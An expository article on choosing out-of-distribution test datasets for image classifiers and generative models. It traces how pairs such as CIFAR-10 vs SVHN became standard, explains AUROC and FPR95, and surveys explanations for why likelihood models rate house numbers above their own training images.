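# Choosing Out-of-Distribution Test Datasets for Image Classifiers and Generative Models

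## What is an out-of-distribution test set, and where did the usual ones come from?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different distribution than a model's training data. An image classifier trained on ten kinds of animal and vehicle can only answer with one of those ten, so it will also assign one to a photograph of a house number, often with high confidence. A detector is meant to catch such cases. It gives each image a score and compares that score with a threshold to classify the image as in-distribution (ID) or OOD.

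To test a detector, researchers usually train a model on one dataset, then mix images from that dataset's test split with images from another dataset. The first group is the in-distribution (ID) images, and the second is the out-of-distribution (OOD) test set. Dataset pairs are usually written with the ID dataset first, so "CIFAR-10 vs SVHN" means that the model was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small object photographs, and should flag images from SVHN, a set of house numbers. Swapping the two datasets creates a different test and can produce a very different result.

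### Why a second dataset at all

Test images have labels for checking a classifier's predictions, but not for checking how uncertain it should be about each image. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) therefore evaluated uncertainty in two indirect ways. The first was calibration, which requires, for example, that about 80% of the predictions made with 80% confidence be correct. Ordinary labelled test images are enough to measure calibration, but they contain nothing unfamiliar, so the second test ran the networks on a completely different dataset and looked for higher uncertainty there. This test could only compare uncertainty between the two datasets, because there were still no correct probabilities to check against. The networks were only expected to spread their predictions more evenly over the classes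 for unknown things than for known ones.

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) decided against training on OOD images because OOD examples "can be infinitely many". Their paper, *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, introduced a detector called ODIN. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a draft textbook for a course at the University of Groningen, explains that a network trained to separate the ID images from one OOD dataset will probably do well on that dataset and fail on another.

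One dataset has to stand in for everything the training data leave out, and it can't be used in training. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) point out in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* that anyone with access to it could trivially train a binary classifier to tell the two datasets apart. That classifier would score very well on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, but it would have learned to recognize house numbers rather than to estimate uncertainty. They also concede that no reasonable stand-in exists for some of the cases people care about most, such as an MRI scan that shows a new type of disease.

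For several years, the field had no formal definition of out-of-distribution (OOD) data. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found none in earlier work, including the founding papers, so they wrote their own in *OpenOOD v1.5*. A distribution is OOD relative to the training distribution if, for any share δ below 100%, some region of image-and-label pairs holds more than δ of its probability and arbitrarily little of the training distribution's. In other words, the two hardly overlap. Their example is a picture of a car when the training dataset contains animals. House numbers, bedrooms and mushrooms would also qualify. The definition gives no basis for choosing among the datasets that qualify, and most of the trouble comes from that choice.

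### Classifiers and generative models

Researchers run these tests on two quite different kinds of model.

A classifier turns an image $x$ into one number per class, the logits $l_1, \dots, l_K$, and then turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{l_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{l_j}}$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed a simple detector that takes the largest of these probabilities, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), and treats a low value as a sign that the image is OOD. It needs no retraining or extra parts, and researchers still use it as the baseline for newer detectors.

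The Mahalanobis score, which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2018, ignores the final probabilities and uses the network's features, the internal numbers from which it computes the logits. Write $f(x)$ for the features of an image, $\mu_c$ for the average features of class $c$ in the training data, and $\Sigma$ for the covariance of the features. The score is the (squared) distance to the nearest class average, measured in units of how much the features normally vary in each direction:

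$$M(x) = \min_c \, (f(x)-\mu_c)^\top \, \Sigma^{-1} \, (f(x)-\mu_c)$$

An image far from every class average counts as out-of-distribution (OOD). A large distance therefore means the opposite of a high maximum softmax probability (MSP), which indicates an in-distribution (ID) image, so one score needs its sign flipped before the two are compared.

A generative model learns the distribution of its training images, usually without labels. Several types of generative model can compute a likelihood, the probability density $p(x)$ that they assign to an image, so a natural way to detect OOD images is to flag those with low likelihood. People often quote likelihood in bits per dimension, which is $-\log_2 p(x)$ divided by the number of pixel values (3,072 for a 32 × 32 colour image), so lower means more likely. On some of the most common dataset pairs, raw likelihood ranks the OOD images above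 the in-distribution ones, although Valdenegro-Toro describes density estimation as in theory the best possible OOD detection method.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues use a toy example to show how differently a classifier and a generative model can treat an unusual input. Suppose the data have two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, both drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the label is the sign of $x_1$, apart from a little noise. The input (1, 1000) lies about a thousand standard deviations from anything in the training data. A good classifier has learned to ignore $x_2$, so it gives the same answer as for (1, 0), while a model of the whole distribution would assign the input a density of practically zero. Whether the input should be flagged depends on what the model is for, which can't be determined from the data. It surely should be flagged if $x_2$ is a medical measurement, but if $x_2$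 is the temperature on the surface of a distant planet, the classifier is right to ignore it.

### Semantic and covariate shift

The field distinguishes two kinds of shift in images. Semantic shift is a change in what the image shows, typically a class that was absent from training. Covariate shift is a change in how the images look (style, blur, lighting, compression) while the classes stay the same. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as separate axes. In its driving examples, a system that encounters a bicycle for the first time faces a semantic shift, and a system that has to work at night faces a covariate shift, where the objects are familiar but the system will probably perform worse.

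*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes covariate shift from semantic shift using the distributions of inputs, $P(X)$, and labels, $P(Y)$. Covariate shift changes only $P(X)$. Semantic shift changes $P(Y)$ and therefore $P(X)$ too, since new classes bring new pictures. The survey reports that most work on classifiers uses "out-of-distribution" to mean semantic shift. A blurry dog is still a dog, so a good classifier should recognise it instead of rejecting it. The survey allows exceptions for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where it may be wiser to reject any input that deviates from the training data. A generative model trained without labels has nothing in its training that separates the two kinds of shift.

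Most of the familiar dataset pairs differ in both their classes and the look of their images. SVHN, for example, differs from CIFAR-10 in its classes, colours, backgrounds and framing. If a detector separates the two, we cannot tell from that result which of these differences it relied on.

### AUROC and FPR95

A detector gives each image a score, so its accuracy depends on the chosen threshold and on how many OOD images are in the test mix. Researchers usually avoid this problem by reporting the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of ID images accepted against the share of OOD images accepted as the threshold moves. As Hendrycks and Gimpel explained when they adopted the measure, the area is the probability that a random ID image scores as more in-distribution than a random OOD image.

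You can therefore compute an AUROC by hand. For example, three ID images might have scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and three OOD images 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, where higher means more in-distribution. This gives nine pairs of one ID image and one OOD image. The ID images at 0.9 and 0.8 score higher than all three OOD images, so six pairs are in the right order. The ID image at 0.6 scores higher than 0.3 and 0.2 but lower than 0.7, which adds two more. The AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1, though some papers write these values as percentages. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the detector usually scores OOD images higher than ID images.

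AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If the order stayed the same, raising a score from 0.9 to 0.99 would not change the AUROC, and neither would squeezing all six scores into the range between 0.90 and 0.99. A high AUROC therefore does not show that a model is appropriately unsure about unfamiliar images. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise into a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence in the predicted digit was 91%. Yet the AUROC for telling digits from noise was 90%, because confidence on real digits was usually higher still. They rightly concluded that softmax probabilities are misleading as direct measures of confidence but still useful for ranking.

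The other common metric is FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate. It is the share of OOD images the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of the ID images, so lower is better. In the toy example, a threshold just below 0.6 accepts all three ID images but also the OOD image at 0.7, so the equivalent figure is one in three. FPR95 can be poor even when AUROC is excellent. With a network trained on CIFAR-10 and an OOD set cut from TinyImageNet, Liang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 95.3% for the MSP baseline, but an FPR95 of 34.7%. ODIN improved those figures to 99.1% and 4.3%.

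The choice of which group counts as "positive" can change FPR95 but not AUROC, so anyone comparing FPR95 across papers should check it. Liang and colleagues treat the ID images as positive, which gives the definition above. Zhang and colleagues treat the OOD images as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of ID images wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the OOD ones.

### The datasets

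A dozen or so datasets account for most of this literature, and they fall into groups by image format.

The usual test sets with the smallest images contain greyscale pictures of 28 × 28 pixels. MNIST has 70,000 handwritten digits, notMNIST has letters in assorted typefaces, and FashionMNIST has 70,000 pictures of clothes, shoes and bags in ten categories.

The next datasets contain colour images of 32 × 32 pixels. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 photographs of ten kinds of object, such as airplanes and trucks, and CIFAR-100 has the same number spread over 100 classes. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) has digits cropped from photographs of buildings.

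The remaining datasets have larger images, which researchers often shrink or crop to fit models that take smaller inputs. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces and is used mostly in work on generative models. LSUN contains scenes, with ten categories in its test set. The version of ImageNet that most papers use has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and TinyImageNet is a reduced version with 200 of those classes. Places365 has more than 1.8 million images of 365 kinds of scene. Textures has 5,640 images of 47 kinds of surface and pattern. iNaturalist has photographs of plant and animal species.

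Their makers built nearly all of these to train or test ordinary classifiers. Their second career as OOD test sets came later.

### How the pairs became standard

According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), earlier work on anomaly detection for deep classifiers often relied on low-quality or proprietary data. Hendrycks and Gimpel, whom the survey credits with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection", solved that problem by reusing public datasets. They said one of their contributions was to designate standard tasks and metrics, and they hoped other researchers would take up the tasks.

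For images, their tasks were whole-dataset pairs. They set CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 against SUN, a collection of 397 kinds of scene, and against random noise. They set MNIST against notMNIST, against handwritten characters from a dataset called Omniglot, against CIFAR-10 turned to black and white, and against two kinds of noise. Where sizes did not match, they resized the images. (For text they did something different: they removed some of the topics from a dataset of newsgroup posts before training and used those as the OOD data. Their image experiments have no such held-out-class test.)

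Their results already show that the score depends on the second dataset. The same MSP detector on MNIST gets an AUROC of 99% against uniform noise, 96% against Omniglot, 95% against the black-and-white photographs, 90% against Gaussian noise and 85% against notMNIST. With CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset, Gaussian noise (88%) was harder to detect than photographs of real scenes (91%), which is not what most people would guess.

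CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, perhaps the best-known pair, is not on their list. The reverse pair appeared a couple of months later, when Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on SVHN and tested them on CIFAR-10. They also used MNIST vs notMNIST, and for ImageNet they trained on dogs and tested on everything else. They mention that notMNIST images are the same size as MNIST images, and that SVHN and CIFAR-10 both consist of 32 × 32 colour images. This may explain the choice, since a network accepts input of one shape and a second dataset of that shape takes no extra work to use. They also noticed a problem with the content, because the members of their ensemble agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1.

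Liang and colleagues followed the Hendrycks and Gimpel setting for CIFAR but used TinyImageNet and LSUN, whose images are larger than CIFAR's 32 × 32 pixels. They made two versions of each dataset, one by cropping random 32 × 32 patches and one by shrinking whole images to that size. This choice greatly affected the error rate, even though the network and the source photographs were the same. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, ODIN at the 95% threshold wrongly accepted 17.3% of the cropped TinyImageNet images and 44.3% of the shrunken ones, about two and a half times as many. Liang and colleagues attributed the difference to image content. By a statistical measure of the distance between two sets of images, the cropped sets tended to lie further from CIFAR-100, probably because a crop shows only a fragment while a shrunken photograph keeps its overall layout. Shrinking also leaves artefacts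 in the pixels.

ODIN has two settings to tune, and for each OOD dataset Liang and colleagues held out 1,000 of its images to choose them. They reported that the dataset used for tuning seemed not to matter much. Zhang and colleagues later criticised tuning on images from the same dataset used for testing, which several other papers also did, saying it produced overoptimistic results. They instead set aside validation images from classes that do not appear in the OOD test sets.

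FashionMNIST was released in the same year, but for a different purpose. In *Fashion-MNIST*, Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017) wanted to give people still using MNIST a harder classification problem and make it easy to switch. They took product photographs from the online shop Zalando, trimmed them, shrank the longer side to 28 pixels, inverted the brightness and converted the result to greyscale. The image size, file format and split into 60,000 training and 10,000 test images match MNIST exactly, so the only change a user needs to make, they write, "is to change the URL". Although FashionMNIST wasn't designed for OOD testing, this compatibility makes it a very convenient OOD test set for models trained on MNIST, and vice versa.

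Van Amersfoort and colleagues used the pair the other way round, training on FashionMNIST and testing against MNIST. Their method, DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification), is a classifier that keeps one reference point per class in feature space and measures uncertainty as the distance to the nearest one. They chose the pair because it is "a notably difficult dataset pair", while MNIST vs notMNIST is much simpler. For the difficulty they cite a 2019 paper by Nalisnick and colleagues, but that paper is about generative models and their likelihoods, not classifiers.

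The DUQ results are ambiguous about whether FashionMNIST vs MNIST deserves its reputation as a hard pair for classifiers. An ordinary softmax classifier had an AUROC of 0.843 on it, against 0.955 for DUQ, so the pair does leave room for improvement. But 0.843 is close to the 85% that Hendrycks and Gimpel had found for the supposedly much simpler MNIST vs notMNIST, though they used a different network, so the comparison is loose. Van Amersfoort and colleagues also tested their FashionMNIST model on notMNIST to choose one of its settings. At the best setting, DUQ scored 0.946 on notMNIST and 0.955 on MNIST, a gap smaller than the variation between training runs, so MNIST was no harder for DUQ to detect than notMNIST's letters. The only method in their comparison that beat DUQ on FashionMNIST vs MNIST was based on generative models and scored 0.994.

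By then habit was doing much of the work. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2020) tests its ensembles on MNIST vs notMNIST and CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, and when Yang and colleagues needed one example of an OOD benchmark for their survey, they gave CIFAR-10 vs SVHN. Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues (2024), in *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, counted which datasets appeared in 63 papers from 2015 to 2021:

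| Dataset | Share of papers | Papers using it as ID | Papers using it as OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87% | 55 | 39 |
| CIFAR-100 | 57% | 26 | 24 |
| SVHN | 57% | 20 | 34 |
| MNIST | 56% | 32 | 29 |
| TinyImageNet | 38% | 13 | 21 |
| LSUN | 37% | 0 | 23 |
| Gaussian noise | 22% | 1 | 14 |
| FashionMNIST | 19% | 9 | 9 |
| Textures | 17% | 0 | 11 |
| Places365 | 17% | 1 | 11 |

Recalcati and colleagues explain the pattern by noting that established datasets are easy to obtain and process, and that using the same ones as everybody else makes results comparable. Comparability is a good reason, because it is hard to tell whether a new detector improves on older ones if it is tested only on new data. But it also means that a popular pair stays in use whether or not anyone would choose it today.

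The usual test sets for ImageNet models came about in a similar way, but later. Zhang and colleagues trace the use of iNaturalist and Textures as OOD test sets for ImageNet to a 2021 paper by Huang and Li, which others then followed. The OpenOOD benchmark has since sorted the usual test sets into near and far groups, but it mostly rearranged datasets that were already in use.

Teaching material still includes the old pairs. Valdenegro-Toro, writing for students in 2026, lists MNIST vs FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 and ImageNet vs iNaturalist among the commonly used combinations. He sets two requirements for an OOD dataset, which can conflict. It should represent well what the model could meet in the real world, and it must have the same format as the ID data, including the colour channels and input size. MNIST vs FashionMNIST meets the format requirement, but pictures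 of clothing are unlikely to be the main risk for a digit reader in real use. The pair is still not trivial, because in his demonstration a digit classifier with a standard uncertainty method gives some of the garments very low uncertainty.

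## Why do generative models rate house numbers as more likely than their own training images?

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa et al., 2018) compared likelihoods on several of the usual dataset pairs and found that the OOD images got higher likelihoods than the in-distribution images. This finding gave FashionMNIST vs MNIST its reputation as a hard pair.

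Most of their experiments use Glow, which belongs to a family of generative models called normalizing flows. A flow is an invertible function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into an equally long list of numbers, $z = f(x)$. Training adjusts $f$ until the lists from the training images look like draws from a simple "latent" distribution, usually a standard Gaussian. Because $f$ is invertible, the likelihood of any image can be computed exactly:

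$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

The first term is the density of the transformed image under the latent distribution. The second, the volume term, depends on how much $f$ stretches the space around $x$.

The table gives the average bits per dimension for a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and another trained on FashionMNIST. Lower means more likely.

| Images scored | Glow trained on CIFAR-10 | Glow trained on FashionMNIST |
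|---|---|---|
| Its own training images | 3.39 | 2.90 |
| Test images from the same dataset | 3.46 | 2.96 |
| OOD images | 2.39 (SVHN) | 1.83 (MNIST) |
| A single flat shade | 0.59 (mid-grey) | 0.34 (black) |
| Random noise | 15.77 | 8.69 |

The gap of 1.07 bits applies to each of 3,072 dimensions, so an average house number gets a density about $2^{3300}$ times that of an average CIFAR-10 test image. The whole SVHN histogram is shifted towards higher likelihood, so a few odd images can't explain the gap. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) later reported an AUROC of 0.083 on these two datasets, which means that if you draw one image from each, the CIFAR-10 image gets the higher likelihood less than one time in ten.

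Nalisnick and colleagues found the same effect in models trained on CelebA and tested on SVHN, and in models trained on ImageNet and tested on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, though the difference was modest for the two CIFAR datasets. The effect also appeared in two quite different kinds of model: PixelCNN, which predicts an image one pixel at a time, and a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses each image into a short code and reconstructs it.

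The effect disappears when the training and test datasets are swapped. A Glow trained on SVHN correctly assigns CIFAR-10 a lower likelihood than SVHN, and one trained on MNIST assigns FashionMNIST a lower likelihood than MNIST. Raw likelihood therefore does well when SVHN is the training set and CIFAR-10 is the test set, but fails badly in the reverse case, even though both tests use the same two sets of images.

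Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glows, as Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had done with classifiers' predictions, left the gap between SVHN and the training images almost unchanged. Stopping the training early would not have worked either, since SVHN had lower bits per dimension, and so higher likelihood, at every stage.

Glow rates SVHN images as more likely than CIFAR-10 images even when the volume term is the same for every image. Nalisnick and colleagues tested this by training a constant-volume Glow, because the volume term had seemed to be the cause. When the term could vary, the transformed SVHN images were slightly less likely than the transformed CIFAR-10 images, as they should be, but the volume term more than made up the difference.

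### Same mean, smaller variance

The constant-volume version is simple enough to analyse. Call the training distribution $p^*$ and the OOD distribution $q$. The quantity to explain is the gap in average log-likelihood, which is positive when the OOD images win:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)]$$

Nalisnick and colleagues approximate $\log p$ near a point $x_0$ by its value there, its slope $g$ and its curvature $H$ (the matrix of second derivatives):

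$$\log p(x) \approx \log p(x_0) + g^\top (x - x_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(x-x_0)^\top H (x-x_0)$$

Now average this over each distribution and subtract. The constant cancels. The slope term becomes $g^\top(\mathbb{E}_q[x] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[x])$, which is zero if the two datasets have the same mean image. With $x_0$ at that shared mean, only the curvature term is left, and it depends on the two covariance matrices:

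$$\Delta \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\left[H\,(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*})\right]$$

The curvature of the density is negative at a peak. If the OOD data also vary less than the training data, the OOD variance minus the training variance is negative too. The product of the curvature and this difference is then positive, so the OOD data get the higher likelihood.

For constant-volume Glow the curvature has a convenient form. The volume term contributes nothing, because it doesn't depend on $x$. A Gaussian latent distribution with variance $\sigma_\psi^2$ contributes $-1/\sigma_\psi^2$, multiplied for each colour channel $c$ by a squared number $\alpha_c^2$ that comes from the network's weights. If both covariance matrices are diagonal, meaning that pixels vary independently of each other, all that remains is to add up the variances of the pixels in each channel. Write $V_c$ for the total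 in channel $c$. The gap is then

$$\Delta \approx \frac{1}{2\sigma_\psi^2}\sum_{c=1}^{3}\alpha_c^2\left(V_c^{\text{CIFAR-10}} - V_c^{\text{SVHN}}\right)$$

The measured totals are larger for CIFAR-10 in every channel:

| Colour channel | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 61.9 | 49.6 | 12.3 |
| Second | 59.2 | 52.7 | 6.5 |
| Third | 68.1 | 53.6 | 14.5 |

Squares can't be negative, so the data determine the sign, and no setting of the weights can reverse it. That would explain why neither the ensemble nor early stopping helped. Any log-concave latent density (one whose logarithm curves downwards everywhere, such as a logistic) gives the same sign as the Gaussian.

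The differences in variance are not large. Averaged over the 1,024 pixel positions, the first channel's total variance corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.22 for SVHN and 0.25 for CIFAR-10, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

The argument's predictions also match the results. Swapping the two datasets reverses the sign, which explains why the effect occurs in only one direction. Of the datasets Nalisnick and colleagues compared, ImageNet has the largest variance and SVHN the smallest. Under an ImageNet model, SVHN gets the highest likelihood, followed by the CIFAR datasets and then ImageNet. Moving every pixel towards mid-grey, which reduces the variance without changing what the picture shows, raised the likelihood of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They summarised the relationship by saying that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10.

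Still, the derivation needs many assumptions. The means of the two datasets are close but not equal (the largest difference in any dimension is just under 38 of 256 brightness levels). The expansion is only accurate near $x_0$, and real images lie far from the mean image. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so the covariances are far from diagonal. The ordinary Glow that produced the original result isn't constant-volume. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, add that the second-order expansion amounts to treating the whole model as a single Gaussian.

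### High density where no samples fall

A single Gaussian is easy to calculate with and makes the result much less surprising. Suppose the model is a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions that fits the training data perfectly, and the OOD data have the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.9 instead of 1 in every dimension.

The log-density at $x$ is a constant minus $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x\rVert^2$. The average of $\lVert x\rVert^2$ is 3,072 for the ID data and $0.81 \times 3{,}072$ for the OOD data, so the OOD data gain on average

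$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 3{,}072 \times (1 - 0.81) \approx 292 \text{ nats}$$

The log-likelihoods of the ID samples have a standard deviation of only about 39 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), so almost every OOD sample has a higher likelihood than almost every ID sample. The AUROC is zero to eight decimal places, even though the model is exactly right.

But ID samples lie about $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55.4$ from the centre, while OOD samples lie about $0.9 \times 55.4 \approx 50$ from it. The ID distances vary by only about 0.7 either way, so the two groups occupy separate shells, and measuring the distance would tell them apart without error.

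ID samples almost never fall in the inner shell, despite its higher density, because its volume is so much smaller. Moving inwards from radius 55.4 to 49.9 multiplies the density by $e^{292}$ but shrinks the volume of a thin shell by a factor of about $e^{324}$, so a sample is about $e^{32}$ times less likely to fall in the inner shell. The density is highest at the centre, where the log-density is 1,536 nats above the average sample's, but samples almost never land near it for the same reason.

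The region where the samples do land is called the typical set, an idea that goes back to Claude Shannon's work on information theory in 1948. For a single sample, it contains every $x$ whose negative log-density is within some small $\epsilon$ of the average, which is the entropy $\mathbb{H}[p]$:

$$\left|-\log p(x) - \mathbb{H}[p]\right| \leq \epsilon$$

For the Gaussian, this is a thin shell at radius $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $d$ the number of dimensions.

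*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposes that deep generative models can also give high density to images they never generate. In its example of a Gaussian centred on a plain grey image, that image has the highest density, but samples never look grey. Likewise, a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates anything like a house number, and one trained on FashionMNIST never generates an all-black image, even though it gives that image the highest density of any tested. The paper uses this idea to build a detector that rejects images whose likelihood is either too high or too low.

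Typicality resolves the paradox, because a good model can give a very high density to an image it would never produce. But typicality doesn't explain why house numbers get higher likelihoods than the training images rather than lower ones. Random noise is also outside the typical set of a CIFAR-10 model, but its likelihood is far lower than that of the training images.

### The two datasets do not overlap

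Just and Ghosal (2019), in *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!*, disputed the claim that SVHN sits inside CIFAR-10. They found that a plane through pixel space separates FashionMNIST from MNIST completely, but misclassifies about 18% of CIFAR-10 images and 15% of SVHN images. A neural network with three hidden units, given only a 30-number summary of each image, correctly classified 99.1% of the SVHN images and 95.6% of the CIFAR-10 images. They argue that comparing the mean and variance of each pixel separately reveals little about the joint distribution. For example, a small ball in the hole of a doughnut doesn't touch the doughnut, even though it has the same mean and a smaller variance in every direction.

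This is a fair objection to the word "inside", but it doesn't refute the variance argument. The two Gaussian shells in the worked example don't touch either, and the out-of-distribution shell still gets the higher likelihood. The ball and the doughnut illustrate the same problem, because a single Gaussian fitted to the doughnut would have its peak in the hole.

Their experiments are stronger evidence against the claim that every constant-volume model must rate SVHN as more likely than CIFAR-10. They fitted one Gaussian to CIFAR-10 with a full covariance matrix, so that it could represent how every pixel varies with every other. The average log-likelihood was about 5,060 for CIFAR-10 test images and about −199,300 for SVHN, and the AUROC was 1.0. A full-covariance Gaussian is itself a constant-volume flow with a log-concave latent density, because a fixed linear map turns it into a standard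 Gaussian. The second-order expansion is also exact for this model, so the error must come from assuming equal means or diagonal covariances.

The covariances are the more likely explanation. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are so similar that CIFAR-10 hardly varies along many directions in pixel space. If SVHN varies even slightly more along some of them, its likelihood under a full-covariance model falls sharply. Summing the variances of individual pixels misses this effect.

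The alternatives did worse on FashionMNIST vs MNIST, where the same kind of Gaussian reached an AUROC of 0.865. Masked autoregressive flows, which use fully connected networks instead of Glow's convolutional ones, reached 0.918 in a small version and 0.735 in a much larger one. The largest model, another type of flow, fitted FashionMNIST best but scored 0.5, which is chance, so a better fit to the training data doesn't guarantee better detection.

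### Simple images take fewer bits

Serrà and colleagues scored many datasets with a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, and the likelihoods seemed to fall as the images looked more complicated. Images of one constant colour had the highest likelihoods, followed by Omniglot, MNIST and FashionMNIST, which are greyscale with large black backgrounds. Random noise had the lowest, and traffic signs and TinyImageNet, which are colourful and have busy backgrounds, were just above it.

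To test this, they averaged random noise over blocks of 2, 4, 8, 16 and finally 32 pixels a side, each time enlarging the result back to full size. The unaveraged noise is as complicated as an image can be, and the last version is one flat colour. The likelihood rose at every step. None of these images looks like CIFAR-10, so resemblance to the training data can't explain the increase.

They then measured complexity as the size of an image file after lossless compression, for example as a PNG. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed size and likelihood across all the datasets was stronger than −0.9, and for FashionMNIST stronger than −0.75. PNG compression knows nothing about the training data, but one could rank the images by file size and get nearly the same result. (They went on to subtract the compressed size from the model's score, one of several repairs that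 researchers have proposed.)

Ren and colleagues proposed a similar explanation the same year, which Serrà and colleagues describe as attributing the abnormal likelihoods to "background statistics", such as the number of black pixels around a digit.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem put the idea in terms of entropy in 2022. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, start from their identity, in which $P$ is the ID distribution, $Q$ the OOD distribution and $P_\theta$ the model:

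$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log P_\theta] - \mathbb{E}_Q[\log P_\theta] = D(Q\,\|\,P_\theta) - D(P\,\|\,P_\theta) + \mathbb{H}(Q) - \mathbb{H}(P)$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In terms of compression, entropy is the average number of bits needed to encode an image from a distribution under the best possible code, and the divergence is the average number of extra bits needed under a code designed for a different distribution. A detector based on likelihood needs the left side to be positive. A good model makes $D(P\,\|\,P_\theta)$ small, and unfamiliar images make $D(Q\,\|\,P_\theta)$ large, both of which raise the left side. But if the OOD images have much lower entropy than the ID images, they can take fewer bits to encode even with the extra bits included, which makes the left side negative.

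The bits per dimension that Nalisnick and colleagues reported allow a rough estimate of both the entropy difference and the penalty for using the wrong model. SVHN test images take 2.06 bits per dimension under a Glow trained on SVHN and 2.39 under a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, so the penalty is about 0.33 bits. CIFAR-10 test images take 3.46 bits under their own model, about 1.4 more than SVHN test images take under theirs. This entropy difference is much larger than the penalty, so the CIFAR-10 model rates house numbers as more likely. These estimates treat each model as the best possible code for its own dataset, which isn't quite true. When SVHN is the ID dataset, the entropy difference and the penalty both make the OOD images less likely, so likelihood works.

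Kim and Yoon tested the entropy explanation by adding faint random noise to the SVHN images and leaving CIFAR-10 unchanged. Noise raises the entropy of the house numbers without making them look any more or less like animals and vehicles. The AUROC rose steadily and was close to 1 once the noise's standard deviation exceeded about 0.01. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is common, that is between two and three brightness levels out of 256, which a person would struggle to see. The reversal therefore depends on very slight details of the pixel values. The test can't establish whether entropy itself is responsible, because noise also makes neighbouring pixels less alike.

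### Flows learn how neighbouring pixels behave

The entropy identity does not explain why the penalty for coding house numbers with a model trained only on animals and vehicles is so small, at a third of a bit per dimension. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) investigates this by examining how flows work internally.

Flows such as Glow and its predecessor RealNVP consist of coupling layers. Each layer splits the pixels into two groups, often in a checkerboard pattern. A neural network reads one group, $x_{\text{id}}$, and outputs a shift $t$ and a scale $s$ for the other, which then becomes

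$$(x_{\text{change}} + t) \cdot e^{s}$$

The volume term is the sum of the values of $s$, so training pushes $s$ up. But a large $s$ also magnifies $x_{\text{change}} + t$, and the latent Gaussian assigns low density to large values. A large $s$ therefore raises the likelihood only if $x_{\text{change}} + t$ is close to zero, which requires $-t$ to be a good prediction of the hidden pixels. This means an image gets a high likelihood whenever the network can predict its hidden pixels from the visible ones.

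With a checkerboard mask, each hidden pixel has visible neighbours on all sides, and a pixel surrounded by black is probably black. This rule works as well for digits as for shoes. In a RealNVP trained on FashionMNIST, the predictions for hidden pixels were accurate on MNIST digits, which were not in its training data. The scales were largest in large patches of one colour and in plain backgrounds, which make up most of MNIST.

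Kirichenko and colleagues hid a whole half of the image at a time, using three layers that alternated between the halves. The first layer predicted its half poorly, since FashionMNIST doesn't teach a network how to complete a 7 from one half. The second and third layers reconstructed their halves almost perfectly, even for digits. The first layer had encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, which the second layer used to reconstruct the top. This encoding is not specific to clothes either.

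Their other evidence supports the same conclusion. The outline of a digit remains visible in its transformed version $z$, so the flow has preserved the image's appearance instead of encoding its content. Flows can give one dataset high likelihood and the other low likelihood when explicitly trained to do so, so the failure isn't due to a lack of capacity. Ordinary training doesn't require this separation. Many different models fit the training images equally well, and the architecture determines which one training produces. Replacing pixels with high-level features from another network improved detection.

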